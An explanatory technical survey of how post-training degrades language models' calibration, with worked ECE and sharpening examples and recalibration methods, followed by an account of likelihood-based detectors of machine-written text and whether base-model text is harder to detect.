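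### Calibration error and sharpening

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's N answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers n in it:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 of them right. It gives another 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. The first group makes up 0.6 of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06.

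If a calibrated model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its first choice is right 70% of the time. Cubing the probabilities and renormalising changes them to 0.93 and 0.07 and lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.26 nats. The order of the answers stays the same, so the first choice is still right 70% of the time, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.23. Preference tuning can sharpen a distribution in much the same way.

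If training had also raised the model's accuracy to 93%, the same fall in entropy would have left it perfectly calibrated. So we can't tell from entropy whether a model is overconfident unless we also know its accuracy.

Sharpening can also raise measured accuracy. If the second answer is right whenever the first is wrong, a randomly drawn answer is right 58% of the time before the cubing (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 67% after it. A benchmark that samples one answer per question would show a nine-point gain, even though the model's best guess is right no more often than before.

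ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

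### Token, sampled and stated confidence

Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. In a multiple-choice test, it is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, some researchers average over all the tokens, which mixes certainty about the fact with certainty about the wording. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as six tokens, with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five and 0.4 for the city, the average is 0.89.

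Sampled confidence, the share of repeated answers that agree with the most common one, depends on how the question is phrased. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that spreading the samples over several paraphrases of a question made the measured uncertainty better at predicting which answers were wrong.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "very high". Most users can see only this kind of confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

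### Comparisons before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the best-known early comparison, found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. The base and post-trained versions did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. This suggests that the model's confidence changed without a matching change in what it knew.

Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. Most of the later evidence comes from outside researchers working with smaller open models.

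*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that answer. The table gives the result for each base model, followed by the result for its post-trained version with its chat template.

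| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 |

Accuracy rose in all six pairs, by about five points on average, so some extra confidence was justified. But average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22, so confidence rose much more than accuracy. Gemma 3 4B, which almost always picks 17 in Ansari's test, had the largest error. These ECE figures aren't directly comparable with those from other studies because they cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one.

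The chat template explains little of the increase. Without it, the post-trained models still had an average ECE of 0.19.

### Why next-token training should give calibrated answers

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so it isn't surprising that a model trained to predict tokens is calibrated on it. Calibration on free text would be harder to explain, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with different probabilities, and the training loss has no term for their shared meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are still calibrated on meanings, and proposed an explanation.

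They put five worked examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. For factual questions, a second language model reduced each answer to its core and judged which answers meant the same thing. For most maths problems, a program extracted the final result. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

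Their explanation starts from a model that is miscalibrated in a simple way. Suppose that whenever 70% of its answers agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could scale down every wording of that answer until their probabilities add up to 0.6, and scale up everything else to match. Its average loss would fall by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats per answer

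Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its loss, so it should already have made any correction this easy. That last step is an assumption with only partial theoretical support, but it requires only that no easy improvement remains, which is much weaker than requiring the best possible model.

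The correction is easy only if the model can predict when it applies. Because the model writes one token at a time, it must be able to estimate well, before the first word, how likely its final answer is to be Paris. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a maths question alone. Where this distribution was easy to learn, the base model also tended to be well calibrated.

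Reward training, by contrast, doesn't ensure that a model's confidence is accurate. Suppose the earlier model, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, can't tell which questions its second answer is right for. Next-token loss is lowest at those probabilities. But if a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, sampling in those proportions averages 0.58, while always giving the first answer averages 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model's confidence toward 1, although its first answer is still right only 70% of the time. A KL penalty stops it short of 1, but with a β of 0.1 the best policy still gives the first answer a probability of 0.99.

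### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident. Some post-trained models were still well calibrated, so the abstract's claim that reward-based training "systematically breaks" calibration is a little too strong. The theory doesn't predict that these models will be calibrated, but it also doesn't imply that they must be miscalibrated.

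One model lineage made it possible to separate the effects of SFT and DPO. It consists of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, and two versions of Zephyr built on it, one after SFT and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the next-token loss and DPO doesn't. But this is only one lineage, and the choice of preference data or of β could also explain the difference.

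Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident. On maths problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak lead over the others. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter, the model's confidence is only 0.6, even though its most common answer is right. The theory doesn't predict calibration here, because a model can't forecast its answer before working through the problem.

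This underconfidence depends on choosing the answer by a vote among the 50 attempts. A single attempt at such a question has a 60% chance of being right, so a confidence of 0.6 in that attempt is accurate. Sharpening the distribution would improve calibration for the voted answer. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K, the school maths problems, but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct.

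### Does supervised fine-tuning also do damage?

SFT looks worse in measurements on Olmo 2 than in the Mistral comparison. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the base model was better calibrated than all three. Most of the final error was therefore present before preference tuning.

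The two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues used the average probability of an answer's tokens, which can rise because the wording has become more predictable, as in the Sydney example. SFT teaches a model a standard way to phrase a reply, so part of the 0.163 could reflect phrasing rather than overconfidence about facts. The training data may also matter, because next-token training encourages calibration on questions like those in the data, and fine-tuning examples may look nothing like trivia.

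*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares first-token probabilities, to avoid the effect of differences in length, and finds that these probabilities become sharper at each stage in Mistral and Llama lineages. It also reports that the number of confident errors grew by up to 13.7 times. That count doesn't measure calibration, since it can rise when a model simply answers confidently more often. If a model goes from 100 confident answers with 5 errors to 900 with 45, the count grows ninefold but the error rate stays at 5%.

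In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on the same questions, each with a different method, and tested them on seven tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label. For the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes".

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
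|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the model's ECE, although Xie and colleagues conclude that the two methods degraded its confidence. Their discussion gives the better reading, that accuracy rose while confidence stayed as sharp as before. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the ECE fell by 2.8, about as expected if confidence hardly changed. GRPO made the model no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, and DPO made it slightly worse.

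The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so there may have been little left to sharpen. SFT also had an unusual advantage because the training data covered the seven test tasks and included practice at judging answers. The result shows that SFT can produce good calibration when its data match the test, but it doesn't show that ordinary SFT does so.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

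Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models how likely an answer was to be correct, putting the same answer in either the model's turn of a chat or the user's. On MMLU they did this for each of the four options, so the models hadn't necessarily chosen the answers attributed to them.

Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's own turn. The gap was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence as the probability that the model would call the answer true, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "very high". In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the three gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions.

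The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model trusts its own answer because it assumes it had good reason to give it. The tests don't establish that cause. The wording may also contribute, because one version of the percentage question uses "your answer" and the other uses "the answer". The tests also don't show that post-training creates the bias, since base models have no turn of their own to compare.

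Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because only one can be right. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. Putting the answers in the user's turn removed the bias, but the models' confidence in the answers they were shown was still too high.

Post-training also made stated confidence less accurate. When the models gave percentages for all four MMLU options, average ECE rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the post-trained ones with their templates. The test is harsh, since a model that gives "100%" for every option would score 0.75. Tan and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had given, and on TriviaQA the error of stated confidence was between 0.18 and 0.29, about the same as for average token probability.

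### What recalibration can repair

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts the probabilities with a single temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. In the sharpening example, a temperature of 3 exactly undoes the cubing and turns 0.93 back into 0.7. Temperature scaling doesn't make the model more accurate, because it can't change which answer is most probable.

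A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. For example, a temperature fitted on questions a model usually gets right leaves it too confident on questions it usually gets wrong. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset and tested it on others, the ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted to each test dataset.

The paper's method, BaseCal, needs no known answers. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the base model scores it by the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA this lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo 2 7B. On SQuAD, another set of questions, the ECE stayed between 0.21 and 0.32, so the base model's probabilities aren't a reliable measure of confidence on every dataset.

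Another version uses less compute because it doesn't run the base model. Instead, a linear map trained in advance converts the post-trained model's final internal state into an estimate of the base model's. This works nearly as well as running the base model, and about equally well on datasets the map wasn't trained on. A fixed linear map can't supply facts about a new question, so the post-trained model must still contain much of the information needed for calibrated confidence, even though its output probabilities don't reflect it. The method leaves the answers unchanged, so it corrects the confidence but doesn't restore any variety.

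Moving the answer into the user's turn before asking for a confidence score is even easier, and it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Developers can also address overconfidence during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, in reinforcement learning, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. They trained for the two goals separately and report accuracy similar to GRPO's with much less overconfidence.

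Calibration matters most when software acts on the confidence score. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer falls below a threshold. With the original Qwen3-4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few scores lay between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A threshold of 0.7 then gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy, with lookups on 58% of the questions.

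## How do detectors use likelihood to recognise machine text?

Many detectors use a language model, called the scoring model, to measure how probable the tokens in a passage are. They rely on the likelihood hypothesis, which holds that a scoring model assigns higher probability to machine text than to human text. The scoring model doesn't have to be the model that wrote the passage, because text from a sharpened distribution can also be unusually predictable to other models, as in the first section's example.

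Some passages are easier to predict than others, whoever wrote them. The main detectors differ in how they allow for this.

### Likelihood and rank

The simplest score is the mean log-likelihood of a passage with n tokens:

(1/n) × Σ log p(token | tokens before it)

The average log-likelihood is the average surprisal with the sign reversed, so a higher value suggests machine text. Log-rank uses each token's position when the scoring model's candidates are ordered from most to least likely. The top candidate has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on, and the detector averages the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens in the text. A token in tenth place counts the same whether its probability is 0.02 or 0.0002. A lower average suggests machine text.

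*GLTR* (2019) proposed tests of probability, rank and entropy, on the assumption that most systems draw their text from the top of the distribution. This was reasonable for the sampling methods of the time, but it doesn't hold for a model that samples from its full distribution.

### Comparing a passage with its alternatives

A mean log-likelihood of −3 may be low for a weather report and high for a poem. To correct for this, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each passage with slightly altered copies of itself:

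d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′) over the copies x′

Mitchell and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each passage by blanking out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words were gone, then filling the blanks with T5, a Google model. The idea is that machine text lies near a local peak of probability, so most small changes make it less probable, while changes to human text may raise or lower its probability. They call this a test of curvature, because a point that is higher than the average of its surroundings lies where the surface bends downward. The detector also divides d, the gap between the original passage's log-probability and the copies' average, by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities. This typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC.

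In tests on news articles where each of five base models scored its own text, the average AUROC was 0.83 for log-likelihood, 0.87 for log-rank and 0.97 for DetectGPT. Entropy alone averaged only 0.57 on news articles and 0.38 on stories. Entropy here means the scoring model's uncertainty before each token, regardless of which token follows. The next section covers a dispute about how detectable base models' text is.

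The result can depend on the scoring model. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tried the curvature test on GPT-4 text. The AUROC was 0.90 with Meta's very small OPT-125M and 0.71 with the much larger OPT-6.7B. With plain log-likelihood, both models reached 0.94 on the same text. The small model's advantage with plain log-likelihood came from text by smaller generators, which the larger model often rated as less probable than human text.

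### The standardised score, with a five-token example

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model has to process every altered copy. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, kept the passage as it is and compared each token with the other tokens that could have appeared in the same place. When one model supplies both the alternatives and the scores, the formula is

score = (Σ log p(x_t) − Σ μ_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

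Here x_t is the token at position t, and μ_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the log-probability of a token drawn at random from the scoring model's distribution at that position. The mean is minus the entropy, so the numerator is the passage's log-likelihood plus the total entropy. It is positive if the passage's log-likelihood is higher than tokens drawn this way would give on average.

The table shows this calculation for two invented passages of five tokens each. In the first, a machine writes about a difficult subject, and the scoring model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every position. The machine picks the most likely token each time. In the second, a person writes simple prose, and the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at every position. The person picks the likely token four times and the unlikely one once.

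| | Complex machine text | Simple human text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | −0.69 | −0.54 |
| Expected mean log-likelihood | −1.03 | −0.33 |
| Difference, summed over five tokens | 1.68 | −1.10 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 0.82 | 1.47 |
| Standardised score | 2.1 | −0.7 |

Plain log-likelihood ranks the two passages in the wrong order because the human passage is more probable than the machine passage. The standardised score ranks them correctly because the human passage is less probable than expected for such simple prose, and the machine passage is more probable than expected for its subject.

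Fast-DetectGPT was about 340 times faster than DetectGPT because the scoring model can calculate everything in one pass. It averaged an AUROC of 0.93 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT. Human passages typically scored near 0 and machine passages near 3.

Zucchet and Linderman proved that a converged base model's average surprisal on its training text equals its average entropy. The two should therefore nearly cancel on similar human writing, giving a score near 0. *When Less is More* (2026) grouped tokens by the scoring model's entropy and found that, in human text, average surprisal rose by 0.97 nats for each extra nat of entropy.

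Text drawn from the scoring model's own unaltered distribution would score 0 on average, by the definition of μ_t. A machine score of 3 therefore requires something that concentrates the text on likely tokens, such as a sampling setting that discards unlikely ones, or post-training. Bao and colleagues argue that models favour likely words because they learn the collective habits of many writers, while an individual chooses words for their meaning, but this does not by itself explain the score.

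The standardised score also depends on length. If the advantage per token stays the same, the numerator grows in proportion to the length, while the denominator grows only with its square root. The machine passage in the table would score 4.1 instead of 2.1 if it continued in the same way for 20 tokens. A threshold chosen for long essays may therefore miss short machine-written ones.

A more recent version, from *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last few tokens. It measures how much the longer context raises the token's probability, subtracts the rise expected under the scoring model, and standardises the total in much the same way.

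### Binoculars and the missing prompt

A detector usually has the answer but not the prompt, so it can assign high surprisal to an ordinary answer if the request was strange. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem, after a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's reply had an average surprisal of 2.20, well above the mean for both human and machine text in the paper's data.

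Their detector, Binoculars, divides the surprisal of the text by a baseline from two closely related models:

B = (average surprisal of the text's tokens under model 1) / (average surprisal under model 1 of tokens drawn from model 2)

Binoculars divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by the logarithm of its cross-perplexity. Model 1 is Falcon-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and model 2 is its base version. The detector calculates the cross-perplexity from both models' probabilities at each position in the text, without sampling any tokens. An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator. The capybara text had a ratio of 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written. Across several kinds of document, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

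If both models were the same, the denominator would be the entropy. The ratios for the two passages in the table would then be 0.67 for the machine text and 1.68 for the human text. Binoculars makes nearly the same correction as Fast-DetectGPT, but by division instead of subtraction.

### How surprisal varies through a text

Average surprisal doesn't measure how surprisal varies within a passage. Suppose three passages have token surprisals of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2; 0, 5, 0, 5, 0; and 0, 0, 0, 5, 5. The mean is 2 in each case. The variance separates the first passage from the other two, and the changes from one token to the next separate the second from the third.

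Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, built a detector called DivEye on such differences. It describes a text by nine numbers:

- The mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of surprisal. Skewness is high if a few tokens are far more surprising than the rest, and kurtosis is high if extreme values are common.
- The mean and variance of the change in surprisal from one token to the next.
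- The variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the change in that change. Autocorrelation measures whether neighbouring values tend to move together.

One of the nine, the mean change in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, carries little information. The changes add up to the last surprisal minus the first, so their mean depends only on those two tokens and is close to zero in any long text.

To test the idea, Basani and Chen used GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 essays by GPT-4-Turbo on comparable topics. The machine essays had lower mean surprisal and clearly lower variance, while the human essays were more spread out on both measures. This supports the claim that human writing is less even, at least for one generator and one kind of text. But separate histograms of the mean and the variance can't show how much the variance helps detection once the mean is known.

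Basani and Chen attribute the difference to language models choosing tokens to maximise likelihood. But a model that samples draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the likely cause is again whatever concentrates those probabilities. DivEye also uses a classifier trained on labelled texts to combine the nine numbers, so it isn't purely a statistical test.

### Simple human prose and complex machine prose

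Simple human text can be more probable than complex machine text, as in the five-token example. *Alignment Imprint* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason likelihood scores often fail in practice. Its detector compares a base model with its post-trained version, an approach that a later section covers.

People who write plainly are most at risk of a false accusation. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and the 18 essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Writers who have a smaller vocabulary or follow the conventions of a technical field may produce predictable text without a machine's help.

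Detectors can avoid this bias. Schnell also describes detectors built for essays from the Graduate Record Examination. They separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no disadvantage for non-native speakers. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on student essays and found that biases were generally inconsistent across systems. The 2023 rate shouldn't be applied to current detectors, but each one still needs testing on the kind of people whose writing it will be used on.

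### Simpson's paradox in likelihood scores

Averaging over a whole passage can also hide a difference that is clear within each kind of context. Suppose half of a machine's tokens come in easy contexts, with a log-likelihood of −1, and half in hard ones, at −4. Human tokens are 0.3 lower in both, at −1.3 and −4.3, but 60% of them come in easy contexts. Both averages are then −2.5. If 70% of the human tokens were in easy contexts, the human text would look more probable overall despite being less probable in each context, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

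Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, found a similar problem in real text. They took the scoring model's last internal state before each token, a long list of numbers that represents the context, and sorted these states into 50 groups. Across 4,000 texts, the mean log-likelihood was −3.22 for human text and −3.05 for text by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The groups differed much more than the two sources did. In one large group the human mean was −1.78 and the GPT-5.4 mean −1.18, while in another the order was reversed, at −4.13 and −4.65. GPT-5.4 text still had the higher mean overall, as expected, so this isn't a full Simpson's paradox, and they say they use the term loosely.

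Their correction judges each token's score against scores from similar contexts. They trained small networks on about 2,000 texts from each source, including human writers, to predict how scores are distributed in a given context. The new score for a passage, written here so that higher values point to a machine, is

Σ log [P(token's score | context, machine) / P(token's score | context, human)]

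A high log-likelihood therefore counts as evidence of a machine only in contexts where machine tokens tend to have higher values than human ones.

The table shows the AUROC before and after the correction. The last row uses a score from *DMAP* (2026), which places each token on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the total probability of the tokens more likely than it. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second covers the interval from 0.5 to 0.8.

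| Score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.56 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.94 |
| Log-rank | 0.54 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.87 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, averaged per token | 0.63 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.87 |
| DMAP | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.96 |

The correction helped in all 30 of their comparisons, which also covered a fifth score and a set of peer reviews. The corrected detectors had an advantage, because they learned from labelled examples of the generator they were tested on and most of the uncorrected ones didn't. The comparison is fairest for DMAP, because even its uncorrected version learns typical patterns from labelled human and machine texts. Adding the context still raised its AUROC by 0.16 to 0.25 in the table, so the context itself seems to help. The gains were smaller on kinds of text missing from the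 training data.

The uncorrected figures are also much lower than those in the original papers. Kempton and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT does worse on newer models, with its AUROC falling from 0.96 for GPT-3.5 to 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for GPT-5.4. They attribute the decline to newer models being less overconfident, but warn that the older and newer texts come from datasets that aren't fully comparable.

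### Classifiers trained on labelled text

Developers of commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero instead collect texts they know to be human or machine-written and train a classifier to predict the label. The classifier can learn any pattern that helps, including favourite phrases or paragraph structure. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) points out that likelihood detectors generally reduce a text to one or a few numbers, so they discard most such patterns.

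A trained classifier may not work on text unlike its training data. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested a classifier that OpenAI had built to recognise GPT-2. Its AUROC was 0.86 on text from the largest GPT-2 model but 0.75 on GPT-4 text, where plain log-likelihood reached 0.94. Developers can retrain a classifier when new models appear. A likelihood test needs only a scoring model and a threshold, but setting the threshold still requires labelled texts. The falling scores on newer models show that likelihood tests can also go out of date.

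Users may misread the output of either kind. As Schnell points out, "98% AI-generated" isn't necessarily the probability that a machine wrote the text. It may be the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a raw score converted to a percentage.

### The limit on any detector

If we knew exactly how likely a machine and a human were each to write any given text, the best possible detector would flag texts with a high ratio of machine to human probability. Nobody can compute this ratio in practice. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) treats existing detectors as approximations to it.

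Even the ideal detector makes mistakes if both sources can produce the same texts. The total variation distance between the sources measures how far apart they are:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_machine(x) − P_human(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. It is also the largest possible difference between the shares of machine and human texts that any rule flags. A detector's true-positive rate can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, so it is at most the area under this limit:

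AUROC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) credit Sadasivan and colleagues with a bound on a detector's AUROC, based on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text. With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595.

The best detector often falls short of the bound. Suppose machine and human texts differ only in one feature, which appears in 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts. The TV is 0.1, but the best possible AUROC is 0.55. The bound is also specific to one pair of sources. As Schnell stresses, there is no single distribution of human writing, and a model's distribution changes with its prompt and settings, so a detector can be nearly perfect for one pair and poor for another.

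Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a small distance for one text can become a large one for many. If n independent texts all come from one source, the total variation distance between the two possible sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. In the example, a detector that judges one text by the feature is wrong 45% of the time. If it judges a set by whether most of the texts have the feature, it is wrong about 16% of the time with 101 texts and about 2% with 401.

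Their theorem puts the number of texts needed on the order of 1/TV². Fewer can be enough if one source has a feature that the other never has. If 1% of machine texts contain a phrase that people never use, the TV may be only 0.01, for which the formula gives around 10,000 texts. But a set of 100 machine texts has a 63% chance of containing the phrase.

A longer text can help in the same way, although its tokens aren't independent. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) tests whether a particular known model wrote a text, and proves that both kinds of error fall exponentially with length if the other possible sources differ enough from that model. Schnell notes that more text never makes the best detector worse, but that without further assumptions about how the sources differ, its error may not approach zero.

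The reply is most useful for something like a social media account with hundreds of posts. A teacher with one short essay can't collect more samples. And if a person wrote some of an account's posts and a model wrote the others, the posts don't share one source, so the calculation doesn't apply.

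## Is text from post-trained models easier to detect than text from base models?

Commercial detectors flag text from post-trained models far more often than text from base models, even when both continue the same human-written openings at about the same length. Some other detectors, though, distinguish base-model text from human writing well. It is much less clear whether preference tuning itself makes text easier to detect, because the one study that separates it from supervised fine-tuning got opposite results on its two tasks.

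### Continuing the same openings

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Measuring, Localizing, and Ablating Alignment Signatures in LLMs*. They collected 100 each of student essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories from Reddit and opinion pieces from Medium. Nearly all of the texts predate ChatGPT. They split each text into an opening, made up of the first 75 to 100 tokens, and a human continuation, made up of the rest.

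Eight pairs of base and post-trained models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then generated their own continuations at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. The researchers kept only continuations whose length was within 20% of the human continuation's, and removed the opening before running the detectors.

Pangram, a commercial classifier, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 3. When the Llama models continued human-written sentences, Pangram gave the base model's text an average 98.8% probability of being human, compared with 17.1% for the post-trained model's.

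GPTZero seems to have flagged base text at almost the same rate as human text. In a separate test with post-trained and human texts, Pangram's balanced accuracy was 98.2% and GPTZero's was 90.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts flagged and the share of human texts not flagged. If the detectors flagged post-trained text at the same rates as before, Pangram flagged about 2% of the human texts and GPTZero about 3%.

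Pangram was least accurate on scientific abstracts, at only 60%. The unweighted average over the five kinds of text would be 91.5%, so abstracts must have had very little weight in the overall 98.2%.

Anand and colleagues also screened the base models' continuations for garbled or repetitive text and used a judge model to select well-formed ones. This may have widened the gap in detection rates between base and post-trained models, though they describe it as making the test conservative. DivEye, Basani and Chen's detector based on variations in surprisal, flagged 99.99% of texts made of random tokens and 99.95% of texts that repeated keywords. If Pangram and GPTZero also flag garbled text, removing it lowered the base models' detection rates.

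The prompts differed too, with base models receiving the full opening as plain text, usually after a short label such as "The following is a short story". The post-trained models received a chat message that described the task and told them to begin with the first 50 or so tokens of the opening. As a check, Anand and colleagues gave identical plain-text prompts to three pairs of base and post-trained models. Detectors still flagged the post-trained model more often, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B.

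Prompt format therefore explains part of the gap, possibly a large part for Qwen. The check is also imperfect, because the post-trained models wrote noticeably worse text without their usual format. But a gap of at least 31 points in every pair is hard to attribute to prompt format alone.

### Overlap with human writing

Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each continuation appears word for word in a corpus of about 600 billion tokens, mostly from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the corpus, then averaged the lengths of these runs. They also calculated the share of words in matching runs of ten words or more. Each cell in the table gives the figures for human, base and post-trained continuations, in that order.

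| Kind of text | Average run, in words | Share of words in runs of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 / 8.8 / 6.3 | 65% / 38% / 24% |
| Short stories | 10.3 / 6.8 / 5.2 | 68% / 26% / 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 / 5.1 / 4.8 | 19% / 8% / 5% |
| Student essays | 10.7 / 5.7 / 4.9 | 52% / 13% / 8% |
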